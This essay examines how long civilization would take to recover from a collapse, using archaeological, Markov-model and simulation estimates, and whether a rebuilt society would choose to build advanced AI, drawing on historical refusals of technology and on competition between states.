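The first stage runs from hunting and gathering to early farming. Jehn draws on the archaeology of the Near East and a 2024 study by Riris and colleagues, which combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies covering the past 30,000 years. More dated remains from a period suggest that more people were alive, so the dates roughly show when populations fell and how soon they grew back. Most recoveries took 100 to 500 years, and the longest took 2,000. Jehn estimates that the whole stage would typically take about 2,000 years,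 or perhaps 500 after a partial setback.

For the second stage, from early farming to a complex society without industry, he uses Seshat, a large database of past societies. Wand and Hoyer (2024) used it to trace how complexity grew in 23 regional histories. An S-shaped curve fitted them best, with slow change at first, then around 2,500 years of growth, and then a plateau.

The last stage has the least evidence behind it. Jehn estimates that going from a pre-industrial society to one like today's richest countries takes 500 years, with about 300 years of slow preparation and 200 of rapid change. He bases this on the share of workers in farming since 1300, which began to fall in some countries around 1500. China cut its share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could use technology from countries that had already industrialized.

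| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reader of Rodriguez's draft | Hunting and gathering | Industrial society | About 200 |
| Rodriguez, best guess | Hunting and gathering | Industrial society | 100 to 3,700 |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic guess | Hunting and gathering | Industrial society | 1,000 to 33,000 |
| Jehn, all three stages | Hunting and gathering | Modern developed country | 3,400 to 8,500 |
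| Jehn, last stage only | Complex pre-industrial society | Modern developed country | About 500 |

Jehn's central estimate is about eight times the middle of Rodriguez's best-guess range, mainly because he doesn't lower it to account for survivors' head start. If survivors rebuilt 2.7 to 90 times faster than civilization first developed, as she expects, his 5,000 years would shrink to between about 60 and 1,900. He also allows 2,000 years for farming to develop, which she expects to take only a few years, and his estimate runs to a later stage of recovery than hers.

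His range is also much narrower than hers, because he measures how long each stage took when it succeeded, under good conditions. Rodriguez tries to include the time people might spend waiting for those conditions. Only her distribution could include a society that stayed at the level of Song China for 20,000 years. Societies did stop growing more complex before they reached industry, as the plateau in the Seshat data shows.

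Jehn acknowledges that his figures are very rough and that no single society went through all three stages at these typical speeds. He thinks people would probably return to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years but is unsure whether they would get further. Riris and colleagues also found that populations recovered faster if they had been through more setbacks before. Jehn takes this as a reason to expect a slower recovery from a modern collapse, because today's civilization has had little practice at recovering.

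The depth of the collapse could matter more than the choice between these methods. On Jehn's figures, survivors who kept complex farming societies would need only 500 years to rebuild industry, while those who fell back to early farming would need 3,000. A head start could shorten either wait, and scarce fuel or a small population could lengthen it. Several centuries to a few thousand years therefore seems a reasonable central range for a collapse that leaves people farming. Advanced AI would come later than industry, after a delay that would depend largely on how fast rebuilders could improve their chips.

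### When civilization collapses more than once

Rebuilders would eventually have weapons that could destroy their own civilization, and they might use them before they built advanced AI. *Update an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, a forum post by Arepo, describes a way to calculate the effect of repeated collapses.

Arepo uses a Markov model, which lists the states a civilization can be in and gives the chance of moving from each state to every other. These chances depend only on the current state. A civilization can have pre-industrial technology, have early industrial technology, or be in a "time of perils", Carl Sagan's name for the period when people can destroy civilization but have nowhere else to live. Arepo separates the current time of perils, which began in 1945, from any later ones, because later civilizations might face different odds. A more advanced civilization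 has at least two independent settlements, usually on different planets. The process ends when people either spread to other stars or go extinct.

An earlier version also had a state for the struggle to survive immediately after a collapse. Arepo dropped it because Rodriguez had concluded that people would almost certainly get through that period.

In this model, success means spreading to other stars. For the question of whether rebuilders would make advanced AI, we can stop the process when they do so and combine the earlier states into two steps. Let *r* be the chance of recovering from a collapse, and *q* the chance that a recovered civilization builds advanced AI before it collapses again. If both stay the same each time, the chance *P* of ever building it satisfies

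*P* = *rq* + *r*(1 − *q*)*P*

The first term covers success on the current attempt. The second covers a civilization that recovers, collapses again and then faces the same odds as before. Solving for *P* gives

*P* = *rq* / (1 − *r*(1 − *q*))

With a recovery chance of 0.9 and an even chance of reaching AI before the next collapse, *P* is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. *P* would be lower if each civilization used up easily reached resources, so that the recovery chance halved after each collapse, from 0.9 to 0.45 to 0.225.

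| Attempt on which rebuilders first build advanced AI | Recovery chance stays at 0.9 | Recovery chance halves each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45% | 45% |
| Second | 20% | 10% |
| Third | 9% | 1% |
| All later attempts | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| Ever | 82% | 56% |

In the second case, nearly all the successes come on the first two attempts. Arepo describes such a civilization as limited by its number of attempts rather than by time. Hundreds of millions of years on a habitable planet are of little use to people who can recover from only two or three collapses. Saving resources for later civilizations would therefore also be more valuable than helping the next one recover quickly.

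Halving is an arbitrary choice. Recovery might not get much harder over the first few collapses if Rodriguez is right about how long resources would last. A later civilization might also learn from its predecessor's mistakes and avoid a second collapse. Arepo expects the odds to decline over many collapses but says they could improve over the first few.

The even chance of reaching AI before another collapse is also a guess, but we can break it into two parts, how long rebuilders take and their yearly risk of collapse. About 80 years passed between the first nuclear weapons and the AI frontier of 2026. If rebuilders took about as long and faced a constant yearly risk *p* of collapse, their chance of reaching AI first would be (1 − *p*)^80.

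| Yearly risk of collapse | 80 years in danger | 160 years | 320 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 85% | 73% |
| 0.3% | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| 1% | 45% | 20% | 4% |

Expensive energy and metal might lower rebuilders' chance of reaching advanced AI even if they had no trouble re-industrializing. If the risk of another collapse were 0.3% a year and scarcity made progress four times slower, their chance of reaching AI before another collapse would fall from 79% to 38%. Scarcity could also delay dangerous weapons, but that would help only if it shortened the time between those weapons and AI.

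Arepo has built calculators for these models and tried them with optimistic and pessimistic guesses. In the optimistic case, humanity has a 70% chance of eventually reaching the stars from where it is now, and 59% if it falls back to pre-industrial technology. In the pessimistic case, the chance drops from 38% to 22%. Arepo claims no special expertise in choosing the inputs. The calculators don't treat AI separately, so their outputs aren't estimates of the chance of rebuilding to advanced AI. They show that falling back once could lower the chance of reaching the stars much more than one would expect from a recovery chance of 95% or more, because people would have to get through the dangerous period again.

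### Ten simulated futures

Blanco and colleagues simulated repeated collapse over the next thousand years. They imagined ten futures with different resources, forms of government and levels of danger, and ran each one 200 times with small random changes.

In each simulated year, technology grows by a fixed amount and the civilization uses up some of its resources. It collapses when the resources run out or when a random disaster strikes. It then does nothing for a set number of years, after which it gets back a fixed fraction of its original resources and starts growing again.

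Civilizations were active for between 38% and 100% of the thousand years, depending on the future. Two of the ten futures never collapsed, but Blanco and colleagues had included no disasters or loss of resources in them. Another future avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs, and the other seven collapsed in every run. A future under authoritarian rule and scarcity had the most collapses, nearly ten on average.

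We can reproduce the lowest result by hand. In "Living with the Land", a civilization starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It stays inactive for 100 years, then gets back a tenth of its original stock, or 60 units, which last 24 years. This cycle of inactivity and revival fits six times into the rest of the first thousand years, so the civilization is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38% of the time.

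The 100-year delay and the return of 60 units are assumptions. Blanco and colleagues chose recovery delays of between 0 and 100 years to fit the stories behind their futures, rather than basing them on observation. A delay of 640 years, the middle of Rodriguez's best-guess range, would reduce the active time in this future from 384 years to 264.

Recovery also follows every collapse in the simulation, and resources always return to the same fraction of the original stock, so a tenth collapse is no harder to recover from than the first. The simulation therefore can't test whether a collapse might be permanent. It also can't show how much lost know-how would matter, because any civilization with resources counts as active. Blanco and colleagues found that the share of technology surviving a collapse had almost no effect on their main results, which is what one would expect from that definition.

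Blanco and colleagues' results are more useful for comparing ways to reduce the damage. How fast a civilization used its resources and what fraction it got back after a collapse usually mattered most. Near certain thresholds, a small improvement in either could greatly increase the time a civilization stayed active. The length of the delay had a more gradual effect in most futures. Outside the simulation, the delay might depend partly on whether survivors could understand the archives left for them. The researchers compare this to writing warnings about buried nuclear waste that people could still understand in thousands of years.

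### Published chances of failure

MacAskill's reported figures, a 5% chance of failure with coal and 10% without, are among the few published direct estimates. Most other estimates measure something slightly different.

*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* gives the lowest figure, a 0.0513% chance that Earth would never fully recover if an asteroid wiped out humanity. Recovery here means that another species evolves that is as capable as humans of steering the future. The post assumes that this takes 132 million years on average, twice the time since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that Earth stays habitable for another billion years. The chance of failure is then e^(−1,000/132), with both times in millions of years.

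If Earth stays habitable for only 500 million years, as MacAskill assumes, the chance of failure rises from 0.0513% to about 2.3%. Like Rodriguez's, this calculation has the weakness of assuming that intelligent life has a constant chance of evolving again. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once that we know of, so the true rate could be far lower. Even a 1% probability that it would never evolve again would exceed the 0.0513% estimate.

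Other estimates combine failure to recover with other long-term harms. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) models disasters such as nuclear winter that could cut food production worldwide. It includes collapse without recovery as one possible long-term consequence and uses random sampling to represent uncertainty about the inputs. A reader of Rodriguez's draft guessed that a global catastrophe might reduce humanity's long-term potential by about 10%. But that loss could include recovering with worse values, so the chance of never recovering might be lower.

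Some of these inputs come from polls. Researchers building a similar model of a worldwide loss of industry polled an audience at a 2018 Effective Altruism conference after giving a presentation on the subject. A poll can show what interested people believe, but it adds little evidence if they have all read the same few authors.

These figures cover different disasters and different kinds of recovery, so they can't be averaged into one probability. None of them is a direct estimate of the chance that people would rebuild to the point of having advanced AI.

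### Putting collapse into a forecast

A forecaster who wants to know whether anyone will ever build advanced AI has to combine the probability of a collapse with the probability of recovering from one. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that forecasters must state explicitly when an estimate of recovery assumes that a collapse has already begun. A 20% chance of never rebuilding after a collapse is very different from a 20% chance, as of today, that a collapse will permanently prevent AI.

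Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilization collapses before anyone builds advanced AI and, if it does, a 20% chance that people never rebuild far enough to build it. The chance that civilization collapses and advanced AI never arrives is then 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. The chance that civilization collapses and advanced AI arrives late is 8%. In the remaining 90% of cases there is no early collapse, but people might still fail to build advanced AI for other reasons.

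| Chance of never rebuilding after a collapse | Points for "never" | Points for "late" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 44% | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The last row uses the chance of failure from the example in which recovery gets twice as hard after each collapse. Even at that failure rate, a 10% risk of collapse adds less than five percentage points to the probability of "never". A forecaster would add ten points only if they thought that collapse was much more likely or that every collapse was permanent.

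The 20% failure rate is an average over mild and severe collapses. For example, the 10% risk of collapse might consist of an 8% risk of a mild collapse and a 2% risk of a severe one. If the chance of never rebuilding were 10% after a mild collapse and 60% after a severe one, mild collapses would add 0.8 percentage points to the overall risk of never rebuilding and severe ones 1.2, for the same total of 2 points. Severe collapses are rarer but account for more than half of this total. Applying a failure rate estimated only for severe collapses to the chance of any collapse would overstate the risk.

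Setting a deadline changes the forecast much more. Suppose the collapse happens in 2060 and the question asks about advanced AI by 2300. If recovery has the same chance every year and takes 640 years on average, about 31% of the eventual rebuilders succeed within those 240 years, so 2.5 of the eight percentage points from eventual rebuilding count by the deadline. With an average wait of 5,000 years, only 0.4 points count. Collapse therefore lowers the probability of advanced AI by 2300 by 7.5 to 9.6 points, but lowers the probability that it ever arrives by only two. The loss by 2300 would probably be slightly larger, because these waits cover only the return of industry, and rebuilders would still need to make chips.

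The 20% has to cover every reason people might never rebuild to advanced AI. Most of these models focus on whether rebuilders could regain the technology and give little weight to the chance that they would choose not to use it.

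## Whether a rebuilt civilization would choose to build AI

A society that could make advanced chips might still decide not to use them for AI, but only a permanent refusal would prevent advanced AI. A refusal that ended after 2,000 years would only delay it. A society might also build it under strict rules after a long debate, possibly with better results. Many of the reasons to expect survivors to be wary of AI suggest only that they would build it later or more carefully.

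However, a cautious society can end up refusing AI altogether if it requires proof that AI is safe but forbids the experiments that could provide it. The research group AI Impacts describes a similar situation with geoengineering in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Opponents of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because they have stopped even small experiments.

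### Why survivors might refuse

Survivors would have the best reason to refuse to build AI if it had caused the collapse. After a nuclear war, they might fear bombs and remember AI as one of the good things they had lost.

Even small disasters can turn people against a technology for decades. Japan's government has confirmed only one death from radiation after the 2011 Fukushima accident, yet the accident led Germany to close all its nuclear reactors. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, but it isn't sure how much such events cause opposition and how much they just give opponents a memorable example. A disaster that killed most of the world's people would presumably affect attitudes much more.

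Survivors' descendants might also have different values from people today. In What We Owe the Future, MacAskill argues that moral values could easily have turned out differently. His main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks depended on a campaign started by a small group of Quakers. He believes the world could have industrialized and kept slavery. If he is right, a rebuilt civilization could industrialize without wanting to build AI.

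A slower economy would give people more time to object to AI. Companies trained the leading models of the early 2020s in months, before most people had an opinion about them. Rebuilders with 1990s-style chips might need millions of chips and ten years to train a similar model, so a government would probably have to approve the project and keep paying for it, and any later government could cancel it.

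Scientists could also stop AI research more easily before it became a large field. AI Impacts thinks scientific communities have the most influence over a technology in its early stages. It doubts that a taboo on AI would work today, because so many people have already built careers in the field. A collapse would remove that obstacle, since the first AI researchers in a rebuilt world would have few colleagues and no industry to support them.

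### Rodriguez's reply

Rodriguez doesn't find it plausible that survivors would reject technology for good. Every group would have to agree, and she can't think of any technology that every country has banned. Twenty-six countries have banned genetically modified foods, while others grow them. When almost every country has banned a technology, people have usually found a substitute. For example, a treaty prohibits lasers that blind people permanently, so weapons makers developed ones that blind people temporarily.

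Substitutes would be a bigger problem for people trying to avoid industry altogether, because they could give up fossil fuels and still industrialize with charcoal, rivers and wind. Rodriguez concludes that they would have to avoid nearly all technology indefinitely, despite its obvious short-term benefits. She also thinks that forcing the whole world to comply would take advanced weapons and surveillance.

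She estimates that hostility to technology would reduce the speed of recovery by at most a tenth, so a recovery that would otherwise take 1,000 years would take at most about 1,110. But a lower speed only delays recovery, so it can't account for even a small chance that people reject technology forever.

Her reply is also weaker against a refusal of AI alone. Unlike people who rejected all technology, people who rejected only advanced AI could keep tractors and antibiotics, so they would have much less reason to change their minds. However, they would have to decide where to draw the line, and AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI might look much like one updating a search engine. A society could avoid this problem by banning advanced chips too, but it would then lose everything else those chips can do.

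A preindustrial society couldn't enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but a civilization able to build it probably could for a while. It would already have computers, long-distance communications and possibly satellites, and its chip factories would be large and few, so inspectors could find them. Keeping the ban in force for thousands of years would be harder. The most reliable enforcer might be an advanced AI system, which the ban would prohibit.

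Rodriguez acknowledges that norms against technology might last longer than she expects. She thinks institutions and values tend to outlast tools, and notes that many of today's norms go back centuries or millennia, so if respect for science could survive a collapse, a rule against AI might last just as long. She could answer that people often gain from breaking a rule against technology, which puts the rule under constant pressure. That seems right, but the amount of pressure depends on what they would gain.

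### How long past refusals lasted

People have refused useful technologies before, usually in one country or one profession:

| What people held back from | Who held back | For how long | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developing better guns | Japan under the Tokugawa government | About 240 years | Western warships arrived in 1853 |
| Large state voyages overseas | Ming China | From 1433 until the dynasty fell in 1644 | The Ming never resumed them, but legalized private overseas trade in 1567 |
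| Cloning a human baby | Scientists worldwide, as far as anyone knows | About 30 years | Nothing so far |
| Nuclear power | Italy | Nearly 40 years | A law of 2026 began to reverse it |
| Research on geoengineering | Most climate scientists | About 32 years | A journal editor broke the taboo in 2006 |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | Since 1974, with exceptions | Nothing so far, though some trials go ahead |

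Japan is the most famous case of a society said to have given up a technology. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making large numbers of them. The Tokugawa family took control in the early 1600s, ended a long period of civil war and required gunmakers to have a licence. In 1979 the writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan had largely given up the gun and gone back to the sword.

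Later historians dispute this. David Howell, for example, found that farmers kept many guns to protect their crops from wild animals. Regional lords kept guns too. Japan did stop improving its guns, though, because a country at peace under one dominant government had little use for better ones. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers saw how far behind they were. Within fifteen years, Japanese armies were fighting each other with imported rifles.

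Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets into the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. The court then stopped paying for the voyages, partly because they were expensive and partly because it was more worried about its northern frontier. It also banned most private overseas trade, but smugglers and pirates ignored the ban, and the government relaxed it in 1567. China's decision to end its voyages didn't stop people elsewhere from crossing oceans. By 1567 Portuguese ships had been visiting the Chinese coast for about fifty years.

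The refusal to clone humans is closer to worldwide. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has reliably reported a cloned baby. Many countries ban human cloning, and few people have much to gain from it. Gene editing shows how easily such a norm can be broken. Most scientists thought it was too early to edit embryos that would become children, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A Chinese court sent him to prison after the children had been born.

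### Refusals that cost a lot

Some countries have gone without a technology despite large losses. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, cites an estimate of what Germany lost by closing half its reactors. Producing electricity cost $1.6 billion more a year, extra carbon emissions did $1.8 billion of damage a year, and air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. Avoiding nuclear waste and accidents saved only $0.2 billion a year.

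Italy has held out for longer. Its voters voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its reactors by 1990. In 2008 a new government called this a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion. It began planning new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after Fukushima.

In September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power (Los Angeles Times, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The law doesn't authorize any reactors, and construction is years away. In a June survey, about 55% of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, and support was highest among younger people who don't remember Chernobyl. In place of its own reactors, Italy buys a lot of electricity from its neighbours' reactors.

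Refusing to build a technology can also reinforce itself. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, mainly because safety rules became stricter and kept changing. Companies then built almost no new ones, so they missed the practice that usually makes a technology cheaper. Regulators also have reason to keep refusing, because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but rarely when they block something useful. A rebuilt society that banned early AI might therefore keep the ban for a long time without anybody arguing for it again.

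These cases may be weaker evidence about AI than the sums involved suggest. AI Impacts' companion study of geoengineering, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that geoengineering costing $1 billion to $10 billion a year could bring the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits by mid-century. But most of the benefits would go to people who hadn't paid for it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation, and expects the builders of AI to keep more of its value. A ban on AI would therefore probably be harder to maintain.

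Religious rules have lasted much longer than any of these refusals. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* mentions dietary restrictions, though many of the cases it lists have not yet been investigated. Observant Jews have avoided pork for more than 2,000 years, but they have other things to eat, and their neighbours don't have to follow the rule. A permanent refusal of AI would have to last far longer, involve a greater sacrifice, and include everyone able to build it.

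### Competition between societies

When the Western warships arrived, Japan's leaders had to rearm whether they wanted to or not. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls his general theory of this process military–economic adaptationism. Societies choose different technologies, and those whose choices make them richer or stronger can conquer, outgrow or pressure their rivals. The rivals then either copy the technology to protect themselves or lose power to those who have it. A technology can spread this way even if most people would prefer a world without it.

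Dafoe thinks that how much choice people have about technology depends on the scale considered. A village, a company or even a country can reject a technology, and the details of its history may explain why. Over larger areas and longer periods, competition limits which of these choices can last.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that modern states get most of their technology from abroad, and that stronger international competition makes leaders more willing to speed up its adoption because they want to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion. The essay *No True Scotland* describes premodern societies that developed surprisingly different technologies, and argues that more paths are possible than people assume. Its evidence is most relevant to isolated societies, and it considers the objection that premodern cases offer little evidence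 about modern technology.

Competition would probably be weak for the first few centuries after a collapse, when survivors lived in scattered groups with little contact. Making advanced chips would require a large population and a lot of trade, and by then there would probably be several strong states. Competition between them would favour AI that helped design weapons or run factories. Each improvement might look small, so a state could fall behind its rivals long before any of them built AI that everyone agreed was dangerous.

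The chip industry could reduce the competition to build AI. If a rebuilt world could support only one set of advanced chip factories, whoever controlled them could decide for everyone whether to build it, at least until someone else built their own factories.

### Ten societies and one

The number of independent decision-makers makes a big difference over long periods. Suppose that *n* societies are able to build AI, and that each has a probability *q* of abstaining in any given century. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them abstain for *c* centuries is

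P(nobody builds it) = *q*^(*n* × *c*)

A worldwide refusal to build AI ends if even one society builds it. If ten societies each independently have a 99% chance of abstaining in any century, the chance that all ten abstain for 1,000 years is 0.99^100, or 37%. Over 5,000 years, it is 0.99^500, or less than 1%.

| Who decides | 1,000 years | 5,000 years | 100,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten societies, each 99% likely to abstain per century | 37% | 0.7% | About 0% |
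| Ten societies, each 99.9% likely | 90% | 61% | Under 0.01% |
| One dominant state, 99% likely | 90% | 61% | Under 0.01% |
| One dominant state, 99.9% likely | 99% | 95% | 37% |

The lower rows show what happens if one state controls the whole world, or at least every place that could make the chips. Such a state has no rivals to fear, so the pressure Dafoe describes mostly disappears. But 99.9% per century is an extreme assumption. The Tokugawa government lasted about 265 years, and few governments last much longer. A world state would have to keep the same policy through every coup, reform and disputed succession, and any government that replaced it would have to keep that policy too. A world state's rulers might also decide to build AI to stay in power.

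A shared creed would also break the independence assumption, because it would influence all ten societies at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they share a creed strong enough to stop them from ever building AI, and that otherwise they behave like the ten societies in the first row. The chance that none of them has built it after 5,000 years rises from under 1% to about 11%. After 100,000 years it is still 10%, nearly all of it due to the possibility of such a creed. Real creeds tend to split and change, so 10% may be too high, but there is no good way to estimate the true chance.

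Refusals might also become firmer over time. If a dominant state had a 1% chance of giving in during the first century, and that chance halved every thousand years, it would have about an 86% chance of never building AI. With ten independent societies facing the same falling risk, the chance that none ever built it would be about 22%. In Italy resistance weakened as memories faded, whereas many religious rules became habits that believers rarely question. Whether a refusal of AI faded or became a habit would matter more than how strongly the first survivors felt about it.

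### Knowing that AI once worked

Rebuilders who knew that AI had once worked might be as willing to fund it as governments were to fund nuclear weapons after the first bomb. They would also know that their rivals knew it had worked. A rumour that a neighbour was running a model from an old archive could start a race to build AI.

After Hiroshima, the world knew that nuclear weapons worked and how terrible they were. Nine more countries then built them. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Fear seems to have limited the use of nuclear weapons more than it stopped countries from building them.

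AI might be different from nuclear weapons if people believed that it had destroyed the society that built it. The United States came out of the Second World War stronger, so other governments had a reason to copy its weapons. A government that expected AI to destroy its own country would see no competitive advantage in building it first. But this would hold only as long as everyone kept believing it. An engineer could say that the old builders had been careless and that a better design would be safe, and after 500 years nobody alive could contradict him from experience.

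If the collapse came before advanced AI, survivors would have no AI disaster to remember. They would find books about AI, including warnings that had not yet come true, and perhaps early models.

Past refusals suggest that rebuilders could delay AI by generations, or by centuries if one government was strong enough. A permanent refusal seems unlikely while several independent societies compete. It is more plausible under a single lasting authority or a creed that everyone shares, and the evidence doesn't rule out either.

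### Whether a second attempt would be safer

If rebuilders did choose to build AI, they might do it more carefully. They could study what went wrong the first time and use whatever safety research had survived. Weaker chips would probably improve more slowly, which would leave more time to find problems between generations of AI systems. A smaller number of AI projects would also be easier to supervise.

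Other features of a rebuilt world would make the second attempt more dangerous. Poor or threatened states might take risks that rich ones would avoid. Rebuilders would also inherit published methods, so once they had enough chips, they could go from simple programs to powerful AI much faster than the original researchers did. If values are as contingent as MacAskill thinks, the people in charge could as easily be crueller than today's leaders as kinder. A single world state might prevent a race to build AI, but AI could help a tyrannical one stay in power.

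Caution could also keep rebuilders from building advanced AI. They would still have weapons capable of destroying civilization, so slower progress would raise the risk of another collapse before they finished. The extra time would be worth it only if it made AI much safer or let them reduce the other risks as well.

People who disagree about this often disagree about why AI is dangerous. If the main danger is haste, a civilization that moves more slowly and has painful memories of collapse could do much better. If the main danger is that nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers, rebuilders would face the same technical problem with fewer researchers and worse computers, though they might have longer to solve it. AI Impacts adds that nuclear risk grows roughly with the number of reactors, while a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Rules that worked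 as well as those for nuclear power might therefore not be enough.

Survivors' descendants could also draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. Anyone able to try building advanced AI again would be descended from people who lived through the first attempt, so they might conclude that humanity can survive such a disaster, when it had only been lucky.
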